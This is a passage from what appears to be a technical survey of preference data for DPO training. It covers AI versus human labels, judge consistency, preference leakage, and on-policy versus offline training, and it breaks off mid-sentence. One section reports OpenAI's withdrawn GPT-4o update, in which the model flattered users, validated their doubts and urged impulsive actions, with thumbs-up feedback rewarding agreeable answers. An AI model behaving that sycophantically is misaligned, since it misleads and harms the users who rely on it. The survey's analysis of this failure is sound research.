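Datasets with AI preferences take the top three places, and Ivison and colleagues conclude that synthetic data works best. The six synthetic datasets average 58.6 and the six human ones 55.9, but most of that difference comes from the two Arena datasets. The other four human datasets average 57.3, slightly more than the three lowest-scoring synthetic ones. The comparison is therefore good evidence for preferring UltraFeedback, and perhaps Nectar, but much weaker evidence for preferring AI labels in general.

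The Arena models lost their points on safety, where training on Arena votes reduced the starting model's score from 91.8 to 67.3 with the 2023 data and 58.1 with the 2024 data. No other dataset took the score below 89. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers preferred more toxic answers. The safety tests also check whether a model refuses unsafe requests, and later measurements of Arena votes found that voters dislike refusals, which could account for part of the fall. On everything except safety, the 2023 votes did better than any other human-labelled dataset, with a gain of 6.6 points in instruction following. The votes seem to contain useful information about helpfulness, but also a preference that most developers would not want to train into a model.

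The two AlpacaFarm datasets, which come from the same project but have different labellers, are the closest the table has to a controlled comparison. The model trained on GPT-4's preferences scored 0.7 points higher than the one trained on human preferences, but it had twice as many preferences to train on. With only one training run on each dataset, a gap that small can't show which labeller is better.

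### Preference quality against answer quality

Ivison and colleagues also claim that the quality of the preferences matters more than the quality of the answers. They sorted the models that wrote UltraFeedback's answers into strong, middling and weak groups by GPT-4's average scores, and built a set of 10,000 pairs from each group alone. In every set, the chosen answer was the one GPT-4 had scored highest and the rejected answer was a random lower-scoring one. The score after DPO training on the strong models' answers was 57.3, compared with 58.1 for the middling models' answers and 57.5 for the weak models'.

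This result is surprising, since one might expect a policy to learn more from better writing, but it fits the DPO loss, which rewards a difference between two answers and has no term for how good either one is. GPT-4 labelled all three sets of answers, so the experiment can't measure the effect of worse labels. The top two rows of the table compare two ways of labelling the same collection of answers. GPT-4 gave each answer either one overall score or separate scores for several aspects, which were then averaged. Scoring by aspect gained 0.7 points, which is about the same as the spread across the three groups of generators.

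HelpSteer offers some further support. It also uses separate scores for each aspect, but from human raters, and it matched HH-RLHF with about a seventeenth as many pairs. However, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that the quality of the chosen answers is the main driver of DPO's performance, so the claim that answer quality hardly matters probably shouldn't be generalized far beyond UltraFeedback.

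### The same labels under DPO and PPO

A label source might work badly with DPO because of DPO rather than the labels. To check this, Ivison and colleagues also trained with PPO on five of the datasets. Both methods used the same labels, in PPO's case to fit a reward model, but only PPO trained on fresh answers from the policy.

| Dataset | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, scored by aspect | 61.0 | 62.2 |
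| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |

(The researchers cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs for this test, which is why some DPO scores differ from those above.)

PPO outperformed DPO every time, by 0.7 points on average. Under DPO, the best dataset scored 6.3 points higher than the worst, nine times PPO's average advantage, and the datasets ranked in the same order under both methods. This is a fairly strong argument for working on the data first.

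PPO's advantage was largest in coding, at 2.9 points, while truthfulness fell by 2.5. Its average safety score was also 2.3 points higher, entirely because of the Arena votes, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other. The Arena votes thus damaged safety only about half as much with PPO as with DPO. The reason is unclear, but DPO may have learned from toxic answers that other chatbots had written, whereas PPO could only reinforce answers that Tülu itself was likely to give.

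Increasing the reward model from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters raised the PPO score on UltraFeedback from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of the gain came from grade-school mathematics. With Llama 3 8B as the base model, DPO scored 64.1 and PPO scored 64.9, or 65.8 with the larger reward model.

### Scoring one answer or comparing two

The success of scores by aspect suggests that what labellers are asked matters as well as who they are. A labeller can rate each answer alone, or compare two and pick one, as visitors to Chatbot Arena do. Ideally, the two methods would usually agree, because anyone can turn ratings into a preference by picking the answer with the higher rating.

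Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested this in *Peering Through Preferences*, using people and GPT-3.5-Turbo as labellers. Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, generated five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. The labellers rated single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, compared pairs, which they could call equal. The ratings and comparisons disagreed on 59.4% of pairs for people and 58% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

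Most of these disagreements involve a tie under one method and a winner under the other. The two methods picked opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs for people and 8.9% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. DPO does not use ties, so the more relevant figure is how often the winners differ when both methods pick one, which is 34% for people and 38% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. A developer who switched from ratings to comparisons would therefore reverse about a third of the labels that both methods could supply.

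Some of the human inconsistency is probably ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues found that one person's choices agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one side called a tie and the other picked a winner. GPT-3.5-Turbo agreed with the same majority 60.5% of the time, so by this measure it was nearly as good a stand-in for the group as another person was. But differences between people can't explain why GPT-3.5-Turbo was equally inconsistent with itself. Inconsistencies tended to occur when the two answers were similar in quality. In one example, people comparing two answers liked the denser one and found the other dull, while people rating them one at a time marked the denser one down for not following the instructions.

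Ratings also produce more ties than direct comparisons, because labellers mostly use a few values. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated most answers 5 or 6, and 57% of pairs were tied, compared with 47% when it compared the answers directly. Among human labellers, 41% of pairs were tied with ratings and 31% with direct comparisons. Averaging several aspect scores breaks many such ties, which may partly explain why UltraFeedback's detailed scores worked better than its overall score.

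Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. They used these models for best-of-n sampling rather than DPO. Alpaca wrote 64 answers to each new instruction, and a reward model picked the best. The evaluators compared or rated the results against answers from DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model.

| Gain in win rate over plain Alpaca | People compare answers | People rate answers |
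|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Reward model trained on ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |

Training on comparisons looks twice as good when the evaluators also make comparisons, but slightly worse when they give ratings. The pattern was the same when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the evaluator. Most tests of DPO report pairwise win rates, so they probably favour datasets built from pairwise comparisons.

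### Preference leakage

A similar problem arises when the AI that helped make the training data is related to the AI that evaluates the trained model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) define preference leakage as the part of the trained model's score that comes from this relationship and not from the quality of its answers.

To measure leakage, the researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, and fine-tuned one copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers. Both large models then judged the answers of the two fine-tuned copies, or students, against each other. For each student, the researchers took its win rate under its teacher (the model that wrote its training answers), subtracted its average win rate under the two judges, and divided the difference by that average. The leakage score is the mean of the two students'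 results. For example, if a student wins 60% of comparisons under its teacher and 40% under the other judge, its average is 50% and its result is 10/50, or 20%.

The score for this pair was 23.6%. If the students were equally good, each would have won about 62% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other teacher. Evaluators that were only related to the teachers showed less bias. The score was 8.9% with the closely related GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 2.8% with older models from the two families.

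All those students learned by imitating answers, but in DPO with AI labels, the large model might only choose between answers that others wrote. Li, Sun and colleagues also tested this case. They fine-tuned Mistral on human-written examples, had GPT-4o or Gemini label pairs of existing answers, and then ran DPO on the labels. The leakage score fell to 5.2%, which corresponds to a win rate of about 53% against 47% if the students are equally good.

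The researchers attribute the reduction to the training method, arguing that learning from pairs leads to less memorisation than imitation. But both the loss and the large model's job differed between the two experiments. A teacher that writes the answers passes on its phrasing and layout directly, whereas a labeller can only favour styles already in the pairs. In a later version of the imitation experiment, the researchers had another model rewrite the students' answers to remove their style, and leakage fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. DPO would therefore probably have shown more than 5.2% leakage if the same AI had written the answers as well as labelling them.

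Leakage also varied a lot between teachers. For GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, the score was −0.1% with Mistral as the student and 1.7% with the larger Qwen-2.5-14B. Both evaluators could still be biased, because the score compares them with each other. If they have the same biases and both overrate both students, the score is zero.

These numbers suggest that leakage does distort the comparisons of labellers, but only modestly. GPT-4 scored the DPO models trained on GPT-4 Turbo's labels, but the two are related rather than identical, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote none of the answers. Leakage is also not a major concern for UltraFeedback's lead among the 14 datasets, because half of its gain over the starting model came from truthfulness, as assessed by separate classifiers trained for that purpose.

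### How repeatable AI verdicts are

An AI labeller can also be inconsistent. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare the same two models' answers to 500 difficult prompts several times, with identical instructions and the randomness setting at zero. (Even at that setting, models running on a provider's servers don't always return the same output.) GPT-4.1 judged each pair in both orders, and Yorke averaged the two verdicts. From one run to the next, the result changed between a win, a tie and a loss on 21.2% of prompts.

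The overall score moved by only about a point, because the changes nearly cancelled out. Of the 105 prompts whose verdicts changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. These changes matter little for a leaderboard, which reports the overall score, but they matter more for DPO, which trains on the individual verdicts.

The 21.2% figure overstates the damage to DPO, because the changes cluster where GPT-4.1 saw little difference between the answers. When a separate run had produced an exact tie, 43% of outcomes changed on repetition, compared with about 5% when it had produced one of the two largest margins. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller should be inconsistent about nearly equal answers, so the inconsistency itself is not an error. But if a developer asks only once and records the result as "chosen" and "rejected", the label doesn't distinguish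 a near-tie from a clear preference. Asking several times and dropping the pairs whose outcome changes would remove much of this noise, but it requires more calls to the judge.

The wording of the instructions also matters. When Yorke told GPT-4.1 to put accuracy first, 26.9% of outcomes differed from the default, compared with about 20% from repetition alone. When she asked for a verdict without reasoning, in a prompt that also dropped some other instructions, repeated runs agreed much better and only 5.6% of outcomes changed. But the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, so the model may have been more repeatable because it made fewer fine distinctions.

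*Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, tests nine recent models on tasks such as deciding whether a text is toxic or a request unsafe. Repeating the question, adding a random string of characters to the prompt or swapping the order of two arguments changed 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. Challenging the verdict in conversation changed 25% to 71%, and using an AI persuader changed 62% to 91%. Labelling normally involves one question and no argument, so the 2% to 9% range is the relevant one. The researchers measured it on items they had selected for being borderline, and they did not measure how often people would change their minds on the same items.

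Initial disagreement among the nine models was the best predictor of whether a verdict would change under pressure, better than repeating the question to one model. Anyone building a preference dataset can therefore use a panel of different judges to flag doubtful pairs in a single pass.

Repeating judgments or using a panel of judges can't catch an error that all the judges share. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 open-weight models on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer is designed to look more attractive. The judges agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, less often than guessing would. Yet a small classifier trained on the judges' internal activations and some human labels identified the better answer 84.6% of the time, and 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of surface features such as length. They report that labels recovered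 this way are better for preference learning. Using the activations gave no advantage on two tasks where the judge scored one answer at a time against written criteria and there were no misleading surface features.

### Combining people and AI judges

Human labels are expensive and AI judges share systematic errors, so one compromise is to buy a few human labels and use them to correct many AI ones. Pooling the two doesn't correct the AI labels, because their errors dominate if they make up, for example, three quarters of the data.

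One standard statistical correction starts with the average loss under AI labels for the whole dataset. On a random subset that people have also labelled, it measures how much the loss changes when the human label replaces the AI label, and adds the average change:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underset{\text{all pairs}}{\text{mean}}\;\ell(\text{AI label}) \;+\; \underset{\text{human-labelled pairs}}{\text{mean}}\big[\ell(\text{human label}) - \ell(\text{AI label})\big]$$

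On average, the AI terms cancel, leaving the loss that would result if humans had labelled every pair. The correction is noisy when there are few human labels, but better AI labels leave smaller differences for the correction to estimate.

The best evidence that such corrections can help comes from image generation. *DeDPO* (2026) trained image models with a debiased form of DPO on 25% human and 75% synthetic preferences. The results were competitive with ordinary DPO on human labels alone and consistently better than ordinary DPO on the same mixture. Whether language models would benefit as much is an open question.

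One test in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) simulates the AI labeller by flipping 40% of correct labels at random. Random errors like these are easier to handle than the errors of a real judge. If the better answer should always be preferred and 40% of labels are random errors, DPO with enough data still reaches a positive margin of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4, so the policy learns the right preference, but too weakly. A judge that always picks the longer answer will teach the policy the wrong preference for every pair in which the shorter answer is better, and more data will reinforce the error.

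Another way to spend a small budget for human labels is to route pairs, sending some to people and the rest to an AI judge. Sending people the pairs on which several AI judges disagree may not help much. Bansal and colleagues found that people also disagree more about pairs that get inconsistent feedback, so a single human verdict on such a pair may be little better than another AI verdict. Human labels should help more where AI judges are confidently wrong, as on LLMBar, but those pairs are harder to find because the judges agree on them. Training a router therefore requires some pairs labelled by both people and the AI judge, to show where the judge tends to make mistakes.

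### Users' reactions and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

The cheapest human labels come from people already using the product. Like the Arena voters, they are untrained volunteers, but they give enormous amounts of feedback. *Users as Annotators* (2025) tests DPO on this kind of feedback with 400 simulated users, who each labelled 30 to 50 pairs. Filtering the labels before training gave modest gains. On UltraFeedback prompts, for example, the average reward-model score rose from −3.59 to −3.12 in one setting and from −9.51 to −9.25 in another. But simulated users have only the faults that researchers give them, and the best-known failure with real users involved a fault that no one had planned for.

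In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

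The training method was reinforcement learning with several reward signals, not DPO. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT replies. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks user feedback probably made the shift worse, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

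This is a company's early account of its own mistake, and OpenAI published no experiment that removed the thumbs data and kept the other changes, so the case can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the labels. It does show quite clearly how the usual checks failed. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those that decided the release measured sycophancy. A small group of users who got the update in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' verdict.

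The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem, because users who reward flattery with a thumbs-up during training will probably also reward it when they try the resulting model. This is much the same problem as preference leakage, but with people instead of AI. The labellers and evaluators shared a taste, so the test couldn't show what was wrong with it.

DPO on user reactions would face the same risk, possibly with less protection. OpenAI's main reward signal had restrained sycophancy in earlier versions, and the company could have given the thumbs data less weight. Plain DPO has no separate reward signal to offset the labels. A developer would have to balance the dataset with pairs from other labellers, or raise beta, which would weaken the useful effects of the votes as well as the harmful ones.

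## Training on the model's own answers

Results depend on who writes the answers as well as who labels the pairs. Data is on-policy if the answers come from the model being trained or a recent copy of it, and off-policy otherwise. PPO uses on-policy answers and ordinary DPO usually doesn't, which may be why PPO beat DPO on all five datasets when Ivison and colleagues gave both methods the same labels.

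An offline dataset is complete before training starts. It can still be on-policy, though researchers often treat "offline" and "off-policy" as the same thing. If a developer samples every answer from the SFT model the day before training, the pairs are on-policy at the first training step and become gradually less so as the policy changes.

### Offline, iterative and online DPO

DPO can use fresh answers without any change to its loss. The developer repeats a loop:

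1. Copy the current policy into a generator.
2. Have the generator write several answers to each prompt in a batch.
3. Have the labeller score the answers, and pair a better one with a worse one.
4. Train the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss for $s$ updates.
5. Go back to step 1.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses $s$ to place the versions of DPO on one scale. In online DPO, $s$ is 1, so the latest policy generates every answer. In iterative DPO, the policy trains on a whole dataset before it generates new answers. Semi-online DPO refreshes the generator more often than iterative DPO, for example every 10 or 100 updates. Offline DPO never returns to step 1, and a developer who downloads a public dataset also skips the first three steps.

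### A controlled comparison at Google DeepMind

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, ran an early controlled test of the two extremes. They used four public datasets: OpenAI's summary comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and Chatbot Arena conversations. For each dataset, they trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model to stand in for human raters and used it to relabel all the pairs.

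They then trained policies with 770 million parameters in two ways, both using the IPO loss. The offline policy learned directly from the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, the researchers fitted a second, smaller preference model to the same pairs and used it to label the answers that the policy generated during training. The large preference model judged the results, and the researchers compared policies with equal KL divergence from the SFT model.

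The online policies reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, and they generally won more often at the same KL divergence. The advantage was larger on the summary and helpfulness datasets than on the other two. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for offline training but only one for online training, so the comparison probably favoured the offline policies.

This result is surprising because the model that labelled the online policies' answers was trained only on the original pairs, so those policies had no extra information about what the raters wanted. Tang and colleagues tested several explanations.

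To test whether online policies did better simply because they saw a wider range of answers, the researchers saved all the pairs from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. Training on them in random order did little better than training on the ordinary dataset, except on the Arena data, where it came close to online training. Slight shuffling did no harm, so the answers can come from a slightly older version of the policy.

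Higher-quality answers didn't close the gap either. The researchers generated both answers in every pair with the final online policies, which won far more often than the SFT model, and labeled the pairs with the large preference model. Offline training on these pairs improved only slightly on the SFT model.

Another possibility was that offline policies are too poor at telling good answers from bad ones. The small preference models ranked 70–90% of the pairs in their training data correctly, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. But reward accuracy on a fixed dataset is a poor guide to how well a policy writes. Among the offline policies, it had little relation to the win rate, and the online policies wrote better answers even though they ranked only about half of the dataset's pairs correctly, or slightly fewer.

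The gap also remained on two of three datasets when plain imitation of the chosen answers replaced IPO. Increasing the policy's size to 3 billion and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap only slowly.

Offline training did improve when the SFT model wrote at least one of the two answers. Pairing an answer from the SFT model with one from an online policy after 800 steps worked better than pairing answers from two online policies, one after 800 steps and the other after 4,000. The original datasets, whose answers the SFT models had learned to imitate, were also hard to beat. These results suggest that an answer is most useful when the policy might have written it at that point in training. However, the models were small by current standards, and the raters were simulated.

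### When fresh answers help most

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied which tasks benefit from fresh answers. They built artificial tasks in which the reward depended only on an answer's length. In one, the shortest answers were best, and the SFT model rarely wrote very short ones. In another, the best length was the average length in the data, so the SFT model's answers were already close to it.

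Experiments with PPO varied the number of policy updates, from one to four, between rounds of generating new answers. When short answers earned the highest reward, one or two updates per round worked better than three or four, but when answers of average length did, the number of updates hardly mattered. On AlpacaFarm, where the reward came from a model of human preferences, fresher answers also led to higher rewards for the two other training methods tested.

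The researchers also tested how much it helps to lower the probability of bad answers, which DPO does but imitation does not. Offline DPO clearly beat imitation of the chosen answers in the short-answer task, but the two did about equally well in the average-length task. DPO also raised the reward more than imitation did on AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback.

According to Tajwar and colleagues, this is because most of the probability that a rejected answer loses goes to answers that were already likely under the policy. Suppose a policy can give only three answers, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and one gradient step pushes down the third. With a step size of 1 on the scores behind these probabilities, the third answer falls to about 3% and the first rises to 71%. The second also falls, to 26%, although it was not rejected. The policy's probability therefore quickly concentrates on a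 few answers, whereas imitation spreads it over all the good answers in the data.

This is useful if the favoured answer is good. If it's bad, offline DPO may never correct it, because that answer may not be in the dataset. With on-policy sampling, the policy will soon produce that answer, and the labeller can reject it. This is probably one reason the two techniques work well together. In the short-answer task, on-policy DPO learned faster than offline DPO and PPO and ended with a better policy. In the average-length task, all the methods performed about equally well.

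Fresh answers help most when the best answers are unlikely under the starting model. Tajwar and colleagues think this is common, because people often prefer longer answers than the starting model tends to write.

### The coverage argument

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain the benefit mathematically in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They argue that each update improves the policy and also makes its next answers more informative.

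Suppose the best policy would cite a source in half of its answers, while the starting model does so in 1% of them. If the starting model writes both answers in each pair, only about 2% of pairs will have a citation in one answer and not the other. The remaining 98% don't show whether the labeller likes citations. If the first round of training raises the citation rate to 10%, and the updated model writes the next round of pairs, 18% of them will differ in this way, about nine times as many. An offline learner keeps training on the original pairs, so its share of useful comparisons stays at 2%.

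Kim and colleagues measure coverage by the variance of answers in each feature. In this example, the variance of the best policy's answers is about 25 times the starting model's and about 2.8 times the updated model's. The coverage number $C$ in their theorem is the largest such ratio across all features and all policies within a given distance of the best one. A larger $C$ means worse coverage.

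Their theorem needs several conditions:

- The labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model and judges new answers by the true preferences.
- The policy adjusts the reference model's probabilities through a weighted sum of fixed features, and some setting of the weights gives exactly the best policy.
- The best policy's answers vary in every feature.
- Coverage worsens in a regular way as a policy gets further from the best one.
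- Each batch has at least roughly $C$ pairs, and training on it finds the exact minimum of the DPO loss.

Under these conditions, the policy's distance from the best policy shrinks by a constant factor in every round, until it reaches a limit that depends on the batch size. Let $\varepsilon$ be the error that the developer will accept and $R$ the largest possible distance between the starting policy and the best one. If the true rewards are also bounded, and leaving out constants and smaller factors, the number of labelled pairs needed is

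$$n_{\text{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \max\!\Big(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big)$$

With $C$ at 10,000, $R$ at 5 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the offline learner needs about a million pairs and the on-policy learner about 39,000. Poor coverage increases the number of pairs needed for offline learning at every level of precision, but for on-policy learning it does so mostly early on.

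The offline figure is a worst case, because Kim and colleagues constructed a starting policy to be as uninformative as possible. A real one may be much better. The figure also assumes that the starting policy generated the offline answers. If another model generated them, that model's coverage matters instead, so off-policy data could still do well. Both methods need about $C$ pairs before they learn much, so fresh sampling does not solve the problem of a model that almost never produces a good answer.

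The theory also doesn't fit all of Tang and colleagues' results. Offline training on pairs from their final online policies barely worked, though those pairs should have been very informative, since a policy close to the best one should have excellent coverage. This may be because the theorem assumes perfect training within a simple class of policies, while real training moves a network a limited number of small steps from its SFT starting point. In two of their three tasks, training on shuffled online data came closer to matching online training as the policies got larger, so the coverage argument may fit large models better than small ones.

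Kim and colleagues' experiments agree with the theory's main prediction. On Reddit TL;DR, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with five rounds of on-policy DPO, using a larger reward model to label the answers. For comparison, they trained another copy for five passes over the first-round answers. The on-policy model made large gains, while the other stopped improving early and got worse after its first pass. Both runs began with answers written by the same model, so the difference came from generating new answers in later rounds.

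The second experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 started at 32.0% and rose to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three on-policy rounds. Three passes of off-policy DPO reached 41.3%. The advantage of on-policy training was smaller than in the first experiment, and it did not extend to every test. On TruthfulQA, the off-policy model scored 57.2 and the on-policy model scored 55.5.

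### How often to refresh the answers

Online DPO would be far more practical if the policy didn't have to write new answers before every update. Lanchantin and colleagues tested whether this is necessary by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two kinds of task. In mathematics, a program checked the final answers, and each pair had one correct and one incorrect solution. For ordinary chat prompts, a reward model scored the answers, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. They also trained the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

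| Training | Updates per refresh | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4-1106 as judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 78.7 | 58.5 |
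| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

(The mathematics columns show accuracy, and the AlpacaEval columns show length-controlled win rates.)

In mathematics, refreshing the answers every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them after every update. Offline DPO gained only about half as much as the other runs, even though its answers also came from the model itself, before training began.

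On chat prompts, refreshing the generator every 5 or 10 updates was enough, but training with an interval of 100 was too unstable to use. There were only 1,000 chat prompts, and 32 updates covered all of them, so an interval of 100 meant going through the same prompts about three times with an outdated generator. The right interval therefore probably depends on the number of prompts as well as the number of updates.

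The chat scores need some caution. An 83% win rate against GPT-4 Turbo seems implausibly high for an 8-billion-parameter model, and it fell to 63% when GPT-4o was the judge. Answers also got longer during training because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered the model's MATH500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, whereas training on chat and mathematics together raised it to 57.3. The ranking of offline below semi-online and online training is more reliable than the size of the gains, but it comes from a single starting model.

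Reports from 2026 mostly agree. *CoRe* (2026) describes a model that rewrites search queries for a video platform. It uses semi-online training in phases, with new answers at the start of each phase. It reports practical experience, though not a controlled comparison, consistent with the finding that this method closes most of the gap to online training.

*CroCo* (2026) tests more directly whose answers work best. EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, improved in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on pairs of its own answers. When it trained on answers from a smaller model, aya-3B, it gained at most 1.7 points, and its scores often stayed flat or fell slightly. The paper attributes the difference to who wrote the answers, not to their quality. The answers from aya-3B may well have been worse, but they can't have been useless, because aya-3B improved in 11 of 14 settings when it trained on its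 own answers.

Developers who refresh the generator must also decide whether to update the reference model. Kim and colleagues advise against updating it. Each round of training multiplies an answer's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, relative to the reference model. If the reference model is updated along with the policy, these factors multiply together, and five rounds at a beta of 0.1 have the same effect as one round at 0.02. In their experiments, a related method that updates its reference model every round peaked at a win rate of 43.8% after three rounds and fell to 42.9% after five. In mathematics, however, Lanchantin and colleagues found that a fixed reference model made answers more likely to collapse to very short ones. Developers probably have to test both options on their task.

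### Making old answers behave like new ones

If answers help most when the policy might have written them, a developer could keep an off-policy dataset and give more weight to the pairs that meet this condition. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, do this by multiplying each pair's DPO loss by a weight for each of its two answers. The basic weight is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the current policy gives to the answer's tokens:

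$$w(x,y) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. If both answers have a weight of 0.6, the pair has a weight of 0.36. If both have a weight of 0.3, the pair has a weight of only 0.09.

This basic weight penalises prompts that allow many different answers. If ten next words are equally likely, each has a probability of only 0.1, even though the policy might well write any of them. Zhou and colleagues therefore divide each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at that point. In this example, that average is also 0.1, so each of the ten words gets full weight.

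On UltraFeedback's off-policy pairs, the weighting raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 20.6% to 24.4% for a Mistral model and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These are averages over five runs, and the gains are much larger than the variation between runs. MT-Bench scores hardly changed.

Zhou and colleagues also built new pairs from five answers by the SFT model and one by GPT-4 Turbo. With these pairs, plain DPO reached 37.9% and 44.2% on the same two models, far above weighted training on the old pairs. GPT-4 Turbo wrote some of the answers and labelled the new pairs, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to the model's own answers. Still, weighting can't add answers that are missing from the dataset.

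*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) changes the training procedure instead of weighting whole pairs. It regularly copies an earlier version of the policy into the reference model and limits the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each token. In tests of instruction following, online training had a win rate 1.3 to 1.6 times that of offline training. The two changes closed this gap when applied to offline training on the same data. In mathematics, they allowed a version of GRPO to sample answers up to 64 times less often without losing accuracy.

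Liu and colleagues justify the method with a theory of how people perceive probabilities, but the results don't depend on that theory. The method works only if the reference model gives the offline answers a fairly high probability at the start. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that offline pairs work better when the SFT model could have written them.

### What fresh answers cost

The most obvious drawback is the extra sampling. With two answers per round, five rounds of on-policy DPO require ten answers and five labels for each prompt, while offline DPO requires two answers and one label. Lanchantin and colleagues used 8 high-end GPUs to generate answers and 32 for training. They had to skip about half of the math prompts in each batch because the sampled answers were all correct or all incorrect and so could not form a pair.

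Semi-online training reduces some of this overhead. The generator stays the same between refreshes, so it can write answers to many prompts in parallel while the policy trains. *CoRe* notes that copying the policy to the generator takes only seconds, but that those seconds add up over tens of thousands of updates a week. DPO also trains on just two answers per prompt, whereas GRPO trains on every answer it samples.

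Labelling is harder to cut back, because new answers need labels throughout training. People can't label them between updates, so a developer who wants to use human preferences usually has to train a reward model on them first. As training continues, the answers that model labels look less and less like the ones it learned from. Tang and colleagues found that their small preference models became less accurate as the online policies moved away from the original data. The policies' win rates rose at first and later fell, because the policies were learning from increasingly unreliable labels. Offline policies also got worse with too much training, but from a lower peak.

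The coverage theorem avoids this problem by assuming a perfect labeller. Kim and colleagues note that, with any other labeller, the policy will learn that labeller's preferences. Training on fresh answers therefore makes the choice of labeller more important. If a reward model overrates long answers, an online policy will keep writing longer ones, and the reward model will keep marking them as chosen.

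## When the training loss improves and the model gets worse

Even with a perfect labeller, a falling DPO loss doesn't guarantee better answers, because the probability of the chosen answer can fall too (likelihood displacement).

Suppose beta is 0.1 and training lowers the log-probability of the chosen answer by 10 and that of the rejected answer by 28. The reward margin is then 0.1 × (−10 + 28) = 1.8, and the loss has dropped from 0.693 to $-\ln\sigma(1.8)$, about 0.153. Training looks successful by both loss and reward accuracy, but the policy is now $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times less likely to write the chosen answer than before training.

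A fall in an answer's log-probability may be less alarming than it sounds. The log-probability is a sum over tokens, so in a 200-token answer a fall of 10 makes each token only about 5% less likely on average. The policy may also have shifted probability to a different wording of the same answer. The damage depends on which answers became more likely instead.

Some decline is to be expected. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a later paper by Rafailov and colleagues that predicts it from theory, and there is also a simpler reason. If the reference model wrote the answers, their average log-ratio is minus a KL divergence, so it is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model. On new pairs from the reference model, the chosen answers can therefore gain log-probability on average only if the rejected ones lose more.

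### Why DPO allows it

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected answer, meaning the directions in which the policy's parameters would have to move to make each answer more likely. A DPO step on one pair moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$. For a small step, the changes are proportional to

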